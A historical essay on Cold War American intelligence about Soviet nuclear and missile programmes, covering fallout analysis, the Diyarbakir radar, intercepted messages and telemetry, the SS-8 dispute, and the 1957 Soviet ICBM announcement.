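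The claim that Soviet scientists may have made this inference rests largely on interviews with Bethe in the late 1980s. He thought the three years between Mike and the 1955 Soviet test were about the time needed to study the fallout and build a bomb. But he said "I can't prove it", and Hirsch and Mathews concede that they do not know whether the Soviet Union used the information. The documents they cite show that the fallout contained useful clues and that the Americans worried about it.

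De Geer (1991), in *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, doubted that signs of compression would have been enough. His colleagues in Swedish defence research had worked out for themselves that fusion fuel needed compressing, but not how to do it. He thought a better clue was plutonium left over from the atomic bomb that sets off the fusion. Nearly all of it would burn up if it sat beside the fusion fuel, so a significant remainder implies that the two were apart. De Geer found such a remainder in debris from a Chinese test of 1976. He believed that fallout had probably helped hydrogen bombs spread, but his method requires measurements within the first few weeks, before the neptunium that turns into plutonium has decayed, and the Soviet sample from Mike was far too old for that.

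A Soviet physics journal published a translation of Hirsch and Mathews in May 1991, and weapon designers replied in the same journal five years later. *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) denied that Soviet scientists had obtained useful results from Mike's fallout, because the work was not yet well enough organised. Khariton had run weapon design and had reason to defend its originality. *The Khariton version*, which he wrote with Smirnov, had already disputed claims that spies deserved the credit for the first Soviet atomic bomb. On Mike, however, he is supported by the 1955 laboratory report, which was not written for a public argument about credit.

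Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in the released documents to suggest that Soviet designers knew how the American bombs worked. Even after developing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the Americans used the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist add that the security services would probably have claimed credit by now if they could, since that would have damaged Sakharov, who became a dissident. This argument is weaker, because agencies can have other reasons to keep quiet.

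The documents make it very unlikely that the Soviet Union got the design from Mike's fallout. They do not rule out York's suggestion, made in the 1970s, that Soviet designers inferred from the size of the explosion that there was a much better way to build a hydrogen bomb than their own, which they could do without collecting any fallout.

Bethe's best example of learning about bomb design from fallout was British. He said that British scientists told him in 1960 that the United States had given them debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and that they had got the idea of compression from it. This too is recollection, and Bethe's timing is doubtful. He thought Britain had needed about three years to build a bomb from the clue, but De Geer dates the first successful British fusion test to May 1957, about 18 months after the Soviet one. British scientists may have worked faster than Bethe remembered,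 or the debris may have confirmed an idea they already had.

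## Radar watch on Soviet missile launches

Missile tests leave no fallout to collect, so the United States used radar to monitor Soviet launches. From June 1955, a radar at Diyarbakir, in south-eastern Turkey, was aimed at the Kapustin Yar test range near Stalingrad. It recorded when missiles flew, and analysts used its data to estimate where they landed. But it could detect missiles only after they had climbed more than 100 kilometres, and it was badly placed to observe Tyuratam, where the Soviet Union launched its first ICBMs.

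### Built in a hurry

American engineers had detected missiles with a modified older radar in 1948 and 1949, but only on their own test range in New Mexico. William Siebert of Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre in Massachusetts, led studies in 1954 and 1955 which established that a high-power radar could detect missiles from hundreds of kilometres away. According to Stone and Banner, in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, high-power radar was the only feasible technology for the job.

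General Electric won the contract in October 1954. According to *The Diyarbakir Radar* (Zabetakis and Peterson, 1964), a secret article in the CIA's journal, the company had to have the radar working by 1 June 1955 and missed the deadline by fifteen minutes. The company adapted its own high-power television transmitters and put up a fixed antenna 53 metres high and 34 metres wide. The radar, an AN/FPS-17, detected its first Soviet missile on 15 June.

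Stone and Banner, however, date the radar's completion to early 1956. They may be counting from the installation of the electronics that Lincoln Laboratory supplied, which made precise distance measurements possible. If so, the radar was detecting missiles in 1955 but measuring their distance much less accurately.

By 1 March 1964 the operators had reported 508 sightings. David treats these as more than 500 missile launches, but Zabetakis and Peterson write that the radar also picked up orbiting satellites and the aurora. The number of missiles was therefore probably smaller.

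### Fixed beams and coded pulses

The antenna sent out several narrow beams in fixed directions, and the missile flew through them, so the antenna did not turn to follow it. The first version had six beams side by side. In 1958 the Air Force added a second antenna, 46 metres high and 91 metres wide, which provided three more beams in the horizontal row and a vertical fan of seven. Eight transmitters fed the sixteen beams, with each transmitter switching between two beams every second and a half.

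A typical beam was 2.5 degrees wide and 1.8 degrees high. At 800 nautical miles (about 1,480 kilometres), where the radar usually picked up missiles from Kapustin Yar, the beam was about 65 kilometres wide and 47 high. A single echo therefore gave a missile's direction only roughly, but it gave the distance to within 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres).

Measuring distance this well required overcoming a conflict between range and precision. A transmitter's peak power is limited, so a radar pulse has to be long to carry enough energy for a detectable echo from far away. The Diyarbakir pulses lasted 2,000 microseconds. With pulses that long, echoes from two objects less than 300 kilometres apart would normally overlap, making it hard to locate either one exactly.

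Pulse compression solved this problem. The equipment divided each pulse into 100 pieces of 20 microseconds and reversed the phase of some pieces in a fixed, irregular pattern, turning crests of the radio wave into troughs. When the echo returned, a delay line held back the earlier pieces until the last one arrived, and it also undid the reversals. All 100 pieces then added up to one short spike. At any other moment, the pattern did not match and the pieces largely cancelled out. The result had the energy of a 2,000-microsecond pulse and the precision of a 20-microsecond one, which can separate objects 3 kilometres apart.

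The radar also measured speed through the Doppler effect. An echo from an approaching object has a slightly higher frequency than the transmitted pulse, and an echo from a receding object a slightly lower one. For a wavelength λ and a speed v towards or away from the radar, the shift is

f = 2v/λ

Eighteen filters, each 500 hertz wide, sorted the echoes by frequency. At the radar's wavelength of about 1.56 metres, 500 hertz corresponds to 390 metres a second. That was fine enough to distinguish a missile from a slow object, but too coarse to establish how far the missile would fly.

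### The radar equation

Zabetakis and Peterson work out the greatest distance at which one of the radar's channels could detect a target:

R⁴ = (P × G² × λ² × A) / ((4π)³ × S)

P is the transmitter's power, 1 megawatt in their example. G is the antenna gain, which measures how strongly the antenna concentrates that power in one direction, and is 5,000 here. λ is the wavelength, 1.56 metres at the radar's frequency of 192 megahertz. A is the size of the target as it appears to the radar, here one square metre. S is the weakest echo the receiver can detect, 130 decibels below a milliwatt, or 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

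With these values R⁴ is about 3.07 × 10²⁶, and R is about 4,185 kilometres, or 2,260 nautical miles. Zabetakis and Peterson give 2,250.

The gain is plausible, because a beam of 2.5 by 1.8 degrees covers about one part in 9,200 of the whole sky, and a real antenna always sends some of its power in other directions.

A radar's range increases with the fourth root of its transmitter power, so stronger transmitters helped very little. Going from 1 megawatt to the 1.2 megawatts of the 1958 transmitters adds less than 5 per cent to the range. Doubling the antenna's gain adds 41 per cent, because the gain counts both when the pulse goes out and when the echo comes back.

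Detection range varies with the fourth root of target size, so a target a tenth of the size is still detectable at 56 per cent of the distance, or about 1,270 nautical miles.

Pulse compression greatly extended the radar's range. With plain 20-microsecond pulses, the radar would have had a hundredth of the energy and a range of about 710 nautical miles, just over the roughly 690 nautical miles from Diyarbakir to Kapustin Yar.

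With compression, an echo from a one-square-metre target at 800 nautical miles was about 60 times as strong as the weakest one the radar could detect. The horizon and the direction of the radar's beams, rather than its sensitivity, limited what it could detect over Kapustin Yar.

In the autumn of 1960, a more powerful American radar in Greenland, part of a new system to warn of missile attack, reported incoming missiles at the highest threat level. The echoes were coming from the Moon, which is large enough for such a radar to detect despite its distance. Stone and Banner write that an Air Force captain at the site worked this out after switching off the transmitter in the affected sector and seeing the echoes stop.

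### From film to a flight path

Each channel displayed its echoes on a screen, and a camera with an open shutter photographed the screen on slowly moving film. An echo's position across the film gave the missile's distance, and a code of dots and dashes along the edge gave the time. The first data went by teletype to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, and the film followed.

Staff there sorted the echoes on the film into separate objects and numbered them in order. An operator then ran the film through a reader that punched each echo's time and distance onto cards, so each deck held the history of one object. A computer used the cards to calculate the distance, the time and the beam number, which gave the direction.

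The computer next looked for bad readings. It fitted a smooth curve to the distances:

r(t) = a + bt + ct²

It set a, b and c to minimize the sum of the squared errors and discarded any reading that missed the curve by three standard deviations or more. It then fitted similar curves to the two direction angles. From these curves it estimated the object's position and velocity at the middle of the observations.

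An object coasting above the atmosphere follows an ellipse with the centre of the Earth at one focus. Its speed v and its distance r from the Earth's centre determine half the length of the ellipse:

L = 1 / (2/r − v²/μ)

where μ is 398,600 km³/s², a constant that expresses the strength of the Earth's gravity. The direction of motion determines the ellipse's shape. If the ellipse misses the Earth, the object is a satellite. If it crosses the surface, the object is a missile, and the crossing is roughly where it lands. The computer adjusted the ellipse until it fitted all the accepted readings as closely as possible.

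A hypothetical missile is 300 kilometres up at the top of its arc, moving at 3 kilometres a second. The semi-major axis of its elliptical path, L, is then about 3,610 kilometres, and the missile lands about 820 kilometres farther on. Since the arc is symmetrical, its full range is about 1,650 kilometres. If it were moving 100 metres a second faster at the top, the range would be about 65 kilometres longer. A single Doppler reading placed the speed only within a band of about 400 metres a second, which would leave the range uncertain by well over 200 kilometres. The long series of distance readings made a useful estimate possible.

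Treating the whole flight as an ellipse introduced a smaller error. A real missile is under power at the start and slows down in the atmosphere at the end, so it usually lands short of the calculated point. Zabetakis and Peterson put the difference at 10 to 25 nautical miles for short- and medium-range missiles and 50 for ICBMs.

### What the horizon hid

On a smooth Earth of radius R, a missile at ground distance s from the radar rises above the horizon at a height of

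h = R × (1/cos(s/R) − 1)

The figures below are based on approximate map positions. The third row is for the later radar on Shemya, an American island at the western end of the Aleutians. That radar monitored the impact area at Klyuchi in Kamchatka.

| Radar and site | Distance | Bearing from the radar | Lowest visible height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diyarbakir to Kapustin Yar | 1,280 km | 20° | 130 km |
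| Diyarbakir to Tyuratam | 2,120 km | 58° | 370 km |
| Shemya to Klyuchi | 940 km | 300° | 70 km |

The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which probably brings the first figure closer to 120 kilometres. High ground north of the radar could raise it. Even at 120 kilometres, the radar did not detect the launch and probably missed most or all of the powered flight. The usual detection distance of 800 nautical miles implies that the missile was already around 170 kilometres up and some way down the range.

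Some missiles stayed below the radar's horizon. A missile fired for maximum range rises to about a quarter of that range, so it needs a range of roughly 500 kilometres to reach the radar's horizon over Kapustin Yar. The V-2 had a range of about 300 kilometres, so the Soviet Union could have tested any number of missiles of that class on normal flights without the radar detecting one.

### The flights of 1956 and 1957

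In 1956 the radar tracked at least 22 missiles from Kapustin Yar. One was a short-range missile, according to David, and the others flew between 480 and 740 nautical miles (about 890 to 1,370 kilometres). These tracks are good evidence of an active medium-range missile programme but very limited evidence about short-range testing, because most short-range flights would have stayed below the radar's horizon.

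Pesavento (2012) reports that the radar recorded 13 launches in its first month of operation. That is hard to reconcile with a total of about 22 for all of 1956, unless the summer of 1955 was unusually busy or the 1956 total is very incomplete.

In May 1957 the radar tracked two vehicles that American analysts identified as the first known Soviet two-stage rockets. The first stage came down about 50 nautical miles from the launch site, while Soviet radars farther along the range kept following another object. The Americans presumably learned of this tracking through intercepted messages, so they did not rely on the Diyarbakir data alone. A stage that lands so close to the pad would also have to fly almost straight up to appear above the radar's horizon.

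Analysts thought the two rockets were probably being used to test parts for an ICBM or a satellite launcher, which was reasonable since either would need more than one stage. But the actual ICBM, the R-7, began test flights that same month from Tyuratam, where the United States had no radar coverage.

That summer the radar detected a new missile that flew 950 nautical miles, about 1,760 kilometres. The third such flight took place on 13 July. Analysts wrote that no earlier Soviet missile had gone beyond 650 nautical miles, which conflicts with the 740 recorded for 1956. They may have meant the missiles' nominal range, since one of the standard impact areas was 650 away. Either way, the radar data showed within the first few flights that the new missile was clearly a different type.

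Radar could not show what the missile carried, how accurate it was or how many the Soviet Union was building.

### Could Diyarbakir follow launches from Tyuratam?

Pesavento writes that the antenna added in 1958 made it easier to monitor the launch phase of rockets from Tyuratam. He attributes this to atmospheric ducting, in which layers of air bend radio waves enough to carry them around the curve of the Earth. He says ducting occurred over the region in summer and early autumn.

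The geometry makes regular tracking of this kind unlikely. On the most economical path to Kamchatka, a missile is about 600 kilometres up when it has travelled 1,100 kilometres from Tyuratam, but the radar's horizon there is at about 840 kilometres. The missile flies away from Turkey faster than it gains height, so on a normal flight it never comes into direct view. Tyuratam also lies outside the radar's arc. It is at about 58 degrees east of north, and Zabetakis and Peterson, writing six years after the enlargement, give the total coverage as 18 to 49.7 degrees. Their list of sightings includes missiles fired to impact areas up to 2,000 nautical miles away, but no ICBMs.

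Ducting can happen at the radar's frequencies, so the radar could occasionally have picked up an echo from a rocket soon after launch if some of its signal spread outside the main beams. But ducting traps the signal in a fairly thin layer of air, which a rocket crosses in seconds. Such an echo might have shown that something had taken off, but it would not have given a flight path.

Pesavento also credits the radar with detecting Sputnik's launch and first orbits. The claim about the orbits is believable, because a satellite can pass through the radar's beams as it circles the Earth after launch. The claim about the launch is much less believable. David finds that in August 1957 the United States had no system able to detect or track missiles from Tyuratam, and that American officials learned of Sputnik from the Soviet announcement.

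### Shemya

The better place to observe an ICBM test was the far end of the flight. General Electric built another AN/FPS-17 on Shemya to cover the later stages of Soviet tests. A radar there could follow a warhead down to about 70 kilometres above Klyuchi, when it was already entering the atmosphere. Pesavento dates the Shemya radar to 1959 and says it covered four times the area of the Turkish one.

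*The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004), a history written for the National Security Agency, reproduces a 1959 photograph of Shemya showing the radar. The radar is unlikely to have been working much before then, and the completed antenna does not prove that it was in regular use even in 1959. American analysts therefore had to rely mainly on other sources, such as intercepted radio signals, to follow Soviet ICBM tests for well over a year after the first successful flight.

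### The Turkish radar in the press

The Turkish radar did not stay secret for long. Time reported that General Electric ran a huge radar in Turkey for the Air Force, and that it had been tracking Soviet test missiles since mid-1955. This was correct, but the magazine put the radar near Samsun, on the Black Sea coast, almost 500 kilometres from its actual site at Diyarbakir. The Air Force had a radio listening post at Samsun, so the magazine may have confused the two.

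Time also reported that the radar had picked up a 1,000-mile flight in mid-1955. The official records David cites do not support this, since analysts regarded the 950-nautical-mile flights two years later as a new development. Soviet officials reading the article would have learned that the United States was tracking flights from the main Soviet missile range, but not exactly where the radar was or how little of each flight it could detect.

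## Intercepted radio traffic and missile telemetry

The American radar in Turkey could not follow missiles from Tyuratam, but the United States intercepted radio signals from both the launch crews and the missiles. Analysts learned from the crews' messages (communications intelligence) that a new test range was under construction and, later, when its crews were rehearsing. They used the missiles' signals (telemetry) to learn how the missiles performed.

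### Messages on the ground

Much of the public record on the intercepted messages comes from *The Soviet Land-Based Ballistic Missile Program, 1945-1972* (1973), a top-secret history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which released it in 2017 with long deletions. There was little to intercept at Kapustin Yar at first because the launch crews of 1947 talked over field telephones. The first hint was a pattern of unusual flights between Moscow and the range, described in a report covering April 1950 to December 1951, though the report had no firm evidence connecting them with missiles. The traffic grew sharply from 1953. By 1958 analysts had located six impact areas and knew that the one 630 nautical miles (about 1,170 kilometres) away had seismic and acoustic instruments.

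The analysts were listening to Tyuratam almost from the start. They picked up signs of construction there in 1955 and, from September of that year, at Klyuchi in Kamchatka. The same military construction directorate was responsible for both sites. The builders at Tyuratam were pouring huge amounts of concrete for launch pads and blockhouses and building service towers, railways and water pipes, much as at American ICBM sites. One man involved had been chief mechanical engineer at a factory that the returning Germans had described as a centre for V-2 engines. Klyuchi was also receiving supplies and some staff from Kapustin Yar.

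The obvious reason for a missile range to send staff to a remote corner of Kamchatka was to prepare for very long flights. David reports that in 1957, before the first successful ICBM flight, analysts wrote that the Soviet Union might test an ICBM or launch a satellite within a year. This intelligence gave real warning but was less useful for finding the launch pad. When the CIA sent a U-2, its high-altitude photographic aircraft, to look for Tyuratam on 5 August 1957, the planners did not know exactly where the site was, and the aircraft photographed it only at an angle.

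Analysts also had trouble telling a rehearsal from a failed launch. The NSA history describes activity on the range in the first half of 1957 as apparently mainly practice, but Soviet engineers had been launching the R-7 since mid-May. Someone who hears only the countdown may be unable to tell a rocket that broke up soon after launch from one that never left the pad.

A week after Sputnik's launch in October 1957, American analysts thought that another launch, probably of a satellite, was imminent. On 25 October the two sites resumed the kind of activity that had preceded the August missile flight and Sputnik, and analysts took it for practice before a launch. Sputnik 2 went up nine days later, and American officials apparently learned of it from Moscow Radio. From 5 November the crews at Tyuratam ran practice countdowns of four to five hours every day. A Soviet direction-finding network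 was tracking high-altitude balloons, as it had done a few hours before each Sputnik launch. Transport aircraft were also making the flights that had preceded earlier launches, so analysts expected another launch in early December. But the first ICBM flight whose re-entry signals the Americans recorded was on 30 January 1958.

The analysts could tell that the crews were preparing for a launch, but not whether it would come in days or months. They also had trouble predicting the payload, since the R-7 could carry either a warhead or a satellite. In late November they thought a satellite more likely, because the Soviet Union had publicly said there would be 12 to 14 satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific research programme that ran to the end of 1958.

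### A count of launches at Kapustin Yar

From October 1953 to May 1958, intercepted messages disclosed 118 launch operations at Kapustin Yar: 70 successes, 24 cancellations, 1 failure and 23 with unknown results. David describes them as tests of several short- and medium-range missiles, but the NSA's breakdown is narrower. ("SS" numbers are American names for Soviet surface-to-surface missiles.)

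| Missile | Successful | Cancelled | Failed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-1a, a lengthened V-2 | 24 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| SS-1b, a mobile battlefield missile | 33 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Unidentified, probably one of these two | 13 | 9 | 0 | 16 |

The impact areas for the SS-1a and SS-1b were at most about 280 kilometres from the launch site, so the count of 118 leaves out every missile of longer range. It hardly overlaps with the Diyarbakir radar's record for 1956, because nearly all the missiles the radar tracked that year flew at least 890 kilometres. An American estimate that included flights of every type at Kapustin Yar should be considerably higher than 118, and would not contradict that count.

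The cancellations are the most distinctive part of the count, because radar cannot detect a missile that stays on its pad. The count includes only one known failure, and the NSA inferred that both missiles were very reliable. But if all 23 operations with unknown results were failed launches, the success rate drops from 99 per cent to 74.

### The listening posts

Missile telemetry was harder to collect than ground messages because a listening post could receive it only once the missile had risen above the post's horizon. In 1955 and 1956, the US Army's station at Sinop, on the Turkish Black Sea coast, first searched for a 605-megahertz guidance signal that German engineers had designed for a missile called the R-10. According to Bernard, nobody ever intercepted it, possibly because the Soviet Union was not using that guidance system.

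On 20 June 1956 the Sinop station recorded its first missile telemetry, from a short-range missile launched at Kapustin Yar. The signal was at 61 megahertz and carried 16 channels of measurements. Soviet designers had based the telemetry system on a wartime German one. A month later the Americans recorded a second type, with 48 channels.

Bernard's history, which the government declassified in 2021, shows that the Americans began collecting Soviet missile telemetry in 1956. The NSA's own history also dates the first telemetry from the SS-1b to that year. David concluded in 2020, from the evidence then available, that the Americans collected no missile telemetry before 1958. Bernard's annual figures show that this is true for ICBMs.

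| Flights with intercepted telemetry | 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles and vertical shots | 18 | 43 | 62 | 71 |
| Space launches | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ICBMs | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Flights into the Pacific | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Bernard also quotes an NSA manager who counted 54 intercepts in 1956 and 150 in 1957. He was most likely counting recordings rather than flights, since several stations could record the same flight.

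Until early 1958 the only ground stations collecting useful telemetry were Sinop, Samsun and Trabzon, all in Turkey. The first ICBM telemetry came from the end of a flight, when the Army's station on Shemya recorded the re-entry of 30 January 1958. An Army sergeant named Clampett had assembled a receiving system there in an unused building.

The CIA set up its own post in northern Iran, on the grounds of the Shah's hunting palace near Behshahr. The agency first called it EGGSHELL and later TACKSMAN. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* explains the later name as a joke, since a tacksman was a Scottish tenant who paid rent to a clan chief. The post began as a temporary station for listening to Kapustin Yar. In 1959 it started collecting telemetry from Tyuratam, and it grew into a permanent post with family housing. The CIA added a second site, closer to Tyuratam, in 1964 and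 lost both in the Iranian revolution of 1979. Stations at Peshawar in Pakistan and Wakkanai in Japan also began producing useful data in 1959.

Even Behshahr is about 1,300 kilometres from Tyuratam. A missile directly above the launch site had to climb to roughly 130 kilometres before its signals could reach Behshahr, and by then the first stage had usually finished burning. Aircraft could pick up signals earlier in the flight, because the horizon from 21 kilometres up is more than 500 kilometres farther away than from the ground. In 1959 a U-2 flying along the Soviet-Iranian border recorded telemetry from the first stage of an ICBM.

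Telemetry collectors also often relied on intercepted messages to know when a launch was near, because a typical tape recorder of the time ran for 15 minutes and an aircraft could not stay in the air indefinitely.

### Working out what a trace measures

American analysts had no list of what each Soviet telemetry channel measured, nor the scales for converting the height of a trace into units of pressure or temperature. Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret 1964 article in the CIA's journal, explains how they interpreted the signals without either.

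They started from what any missile has to measure, above all its acceleration and the pressure in the engine's combustion chamber. Acceleration has a recognisable shape. If an engine gives a constant thrust F and burns propellant at a steady rate q, a missile that starts with mass m₀ has a mass of m₀ − qt after t seconds. An accelerometer on board then registers

a = F / (m₀ − qt)

Dividing the top and bottom by q gives Brandwein's version:

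a × (K₁ − t) = K₂

K₁ is m₀/q, the time the missile would take to burn its entire mass. K₂ is F/q, the thrust the engine produces for each kilogram of propellant it burns per second.

An analyst can check a suspected acceleration trace by plotting 1/a against time. The points should fall on a straight line that reaches zero at K₁. The check works without knowing how much acceleration a centimetre of trace represents, because that scale affects the slope of the line but not the point where it reaches zero. The analyst must also know which height on the trace means zero acceleration, and can read this off once the engines have stopped.

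The next channel to identify is chamber pressure. Because thrust is proportional to chamber pressure, small irregularities in the acceleration should appear at the same moments in the pressure trace. Engine shutdown helps identify other channels, because the pressures in the fuel system collapse in well under a second, while the turbine that drives the pumps takes 4 to 8 seconds to coast to a stop.

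Brandwein illustrates the next step with a typical acceleration trace. It drops 100 seconds into the flight, when the first stage shuts down, and rises again five seconds later, when the second stage ignites. The second stage burns until 250 seconds. A low plateau lasting 10 seconds comes from small engines that adjust the final speed, and a brief dip at 270 seconds occurs when small rockets fire to pull the empty stage away from the payload.

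The analyst then extends the second stage's curve to find when the acceleration would have become infinite, which here is at 308 seconds. Because the stage lost mass at a steady rate, times can stand in for masses:

mass left at shutdown / propellant burned = (308 − 250) / 145 = 0.40

If the stage burned 20 tonnes of propellant, it had 8 tonnes left, made up of the payload and the empty stage, so the payload must weigh less than 8 tonnes. If the analyst's curve reached infinity five seconds too late, the ratio of remaining mass to propellant burned would be 0.43 instead of 0.4, which is a tolerable error. The larger problem is that the same trace would fit a stage that burned 200 tonnes and had 80 left.

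Finding the actual size required other clues. Liquid sloshes in a tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter D and the missile's acceleration a, provided the liquid is deep enough. In a cylindrical tank the standard formula, for f sloshes a second, is approximately

D = 0.093 × a / f²

At an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, liquid sloshing once a second would indicate a tank about 2.8 metres across. This calculation requires the acceleration in real units. Occasionally, unusual weather bent the signal round the Earth, and a receiver picked up a missile still on its pad. The accelerometer was then measuring exactly one g, the pull of gravity, which gave analysts the scale for the rest of the flight. Otherwise they had to reconstruct the trajectory by computer from partly estimated data.

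Readings from level sensors in the tanks helped analysts identify the propellants. If one tank emptied twice as fast as another of the same diameter, the missile was more likely to be burning its fuel with nitric acid than with liquid oxygen, which works best in smaller proportions. Brandwein warned that each result fed into the next, so an early mistake would spread through the whole analysis.

### The dispute over the SS-8

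This problem of size caused a dispute that lasted more than three years. In February 1961 the Soviet Union began testing a new ICBM, the SS-7, and on 9 April another, the SS-8. According to Brandwein's *The SS-8 Controversy*, one group of analysts reasoned that since the R-7, which the Americans called the SS-6, was large and clumsy, and the SS-7 was smaller, the SS-8 must be larger than either, built for bombs of tens of megatons and for heavy spacecraft. The Air Force later championed their case.

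Some evidence seemed to fit a large rocket. Tracking data from a few good flights led back close to the R-7's launch pad, which could have handled a larger rocket. During the celebrations of the October Revolution in November 1961, a Soviet marshal boasted of rockets that could deliver "100 million tons", apparently meaning the yield of a warhead. Air Force contractors combined a short optical record of a nose cone glowing in the atmosphere with telemetry from the same re-entry, and calculated that the nose cone weighed about 11 tonnes. But they had assumed a cone with a rounded tip, and the calculation would fail for a more complex shape.

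Other evidence suggested that the SS-8 was not a giant rocket. Telemetry from its second stage closely resembled that of an upper stage on a Soviet Venus probe, whose engine was far too weak for a giant rocket's payload. One SS-8 was launched only three days after another. Yuri Gagarin had also flown into orbit on an R-7 three days after the first SS-8 launch, which left very little time to prepare the same pad for a different giant rocket.

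Analysts had also noticed that larger engines take longer to shut down. Chamber pressure fell to zero in 0.09 seconds in an American engine with about 7 tonnes of thrust, and in 0.54 seconds in one with about 680 tonnes. For the SS-8's second stage it took 0.16 to 0.18 seconds, which implied a thrust of 20 to 45 tonnes. Even the top of that range meant a small engine. The other side replied that no law of physics required the relationship, and produced records of a large American engine that a new valve had shut down much faster than usual. This was a fair objection to the method, but it was not evidence that the SS-8 was larger.

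By early 1963 the official estimate included two possibilities, a small missile weighing about 73 tonnes with a warhead of 1.6 tonnes, or a large one weighing about 300 tonnes with a warhead of nearly 8. Three meetings of experts that year moved opinion towards the small missile. The October estimate adopted that view, but the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency still thought a nose cone of 4.5 tonnes or more possible. In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded the missile through Moscow. Its nose cone weighed between 1.4 and 1.8 tonnes, so the figure from the re-entry data had been at least six times too high.

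Brandwein concludes that analysts should follow the data, not what they think the other side needs. That is to be expected from someone who had worked on telemetry, and the advice is harder to apply than it sounds. One of the 1963 panels observed that the evidence for a small SS-7 was not much better than the evidence on the SS-8. Nobody had questioned it, because everyone expected a small missile after the R-7. That expectation happened to be right, but the data alone would not have been enough to show this.

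### Test flights and deployed missiles

*Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) lists the questions that analysts used telemetry to investigate, which concerned range, payload, accuracy, guidance and the pace of development. Test flights were a poor guide to how many missiles stood ready at launch sites. The SS-7 and SS-8 began their tests two months apart, but by the end of 1963 the Soviet Union was deploying many SS-7s but only a token number of SS-8s. The later SS-10 failed on its first flight and succeeded on the next seven, yet the Soviet Union never deployed it.

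This intelligence mattered most in the "missile gap" debate of the late 1950s, when many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in ICBMs. The NSA history records at least 16 attempted launches at Tyuratam between the first Sputnik and the end of 1958, of which nine apparently succeeded. Some of these carried satellites or Moon probes, so even fewer were missile tests. American intelligence officials nevertheless speculated from this activity that ICBM production had begun by 1958. The history cites Khrushchev's statements that production was under way as some support for their view, but he had good reason to say so whether or not it was true.

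A low rate of missile testing was compatible with opposite conclusions. Engineers might have been correcting faults in the missile on the ground, in which case a large force would not be ready soon. Or they might have been satisfied with it, and the factories might have been sending new missiles to launch sites instead of the test range. American stations might also have missed some flights. Someone who already expected a large Soviet force could therefore accept the low count without changing their mind.

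To find deployed missiles, the NSA had to look for the units that would fire them. In July 1959 it planned a project, PREAKNESS, to search a mass of unidentified radio traffic for the communications of the Soviet rocket forces. Its analysts also studied construction work, rail and air movements and military addresses for signs of launch sites. By early 1961, according to the history, they had still learned little of value about the size and deployment of those forces.

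## The Soviet missile announcement of August 1957 and why it was doubted

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had launched an intercontinental missile a few days earlier. American analysts had followed the building of the launch site at Tyuratam through intercepted messages, but no American radar or listening post could detect a launch there. The analysts therefore had to decide how much to believe the Soviet government, which had good reason to exaggerate.

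### Four rockets, one long flight

The Soviet leadership had expected success sooner. In *Memorandum from V. M. Riabikov and S. P. Korolev* (10 April 1957), the head of the test commission and the R-7's chief designer told Khrushchev that the missile had passed two firings on a ground stand and that the test range was ready.

The first R-7 took off on 15 May. *Report of V. M. Riabikov, M. I. Nedelin, K. N. Rudnev* (1957), sent to the Central Committee the next day, describes a flight that went almost to plan for 70 seconds. Then faults developed, and at 103 seconds an emergency system shut down the engines. Searchers found two of the rocket's five parts 300 kilometres from the pad. RussianSpaceWeb's *The R-7 intercontinental ballistic missile* puts the crash 3,197 kilometres downrange, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

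The second rocket stayed on its pad through three launch attempts in June. The third broke up 33 seconds into its flight on 12 July. On 21 August the fourth flew about 6,500 kilometres to Kamchatka. Its engines and guidance worked as planned, according to The Space Review's *Sputnik remembered*, but the container with the dummy warhead disintegrated about 10 kilometres above the target.

### The TASS statement

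TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), printed in *Pravda* on 27 August, claimed that a multi-stage rocket had reached an unprecedented height, covered a huge distance and landed in a specified region. It said the tests had "completely" confirmed the calculations and the design. It added that rockets could now reach any region of the globe without the help of bombers, which air defences could shoot down.

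TASS gave no launch date, launch site, distance, payload or accuracy, and it did not mention the three earlier failures or the loss of the warhead. Only fragments of the warhead could have landed in the specified region, and the test had shown that part of the design did not work. TASS also exaggerated when it claimed that the missile could reach any region of the globe. RussianSpaceWeb gives the R-7 a range of at most 8,800 kilometres, while the farthest point on Earth from any launch site is about 20,000 kilometres away.

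The second half of the statement announced a series of nuclear explosions "in recent days" and blamed the West for the lack of progress on disarmament. American agencies could at least partly check the claim about explosions, and already knew of one at Semipalatinsk on 22 August. The disarmament passage gave readers a reason to be suspicious. Papers Past's *Russia Claims New Weapon*, a press report from that week, noted that talks on a two-year suspension of nuclear tests were about to resume in London.

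### Disbelievers, doubters and believers

Few people seem to have publicly denied the Soviet claim outright. According to the History channel's website, some American commentators doubted that the test had been as successful as TASS claimed. The first American ICBM, the Atlas, had climbed only about 1,500 metres that summer before it tumbled and crashed, which may have made a Soviet success harder to believe. In London, The Spectator's issue of 30 August 1957 compared the announcement's tone to that of a boys' space-fiction magazine and noted that doubt remained. A columnist in the same issue joked about a device that could deliver a hydrogen bomb to Brighton Pier.

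State Department officials left open whether the test had happened and concentrated on its purpose. According to *U.S. Officials Shocked* (1957), in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, they thought Moscow wanted to blackmail the West into major disarmament concessions. The Soviet delegate in London had attacked the Western proposals on 27 August, the day after the announcement. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), by Eisenhower's son John, shows that the President and his Secretary of State spent part of the next morning discussing how to answer the speech and the missile claim together, and decided that the White House had to reply by noon. RussianSpaceWeb's remark that the announcement went largely unnoticed in the West is therefore wrong.

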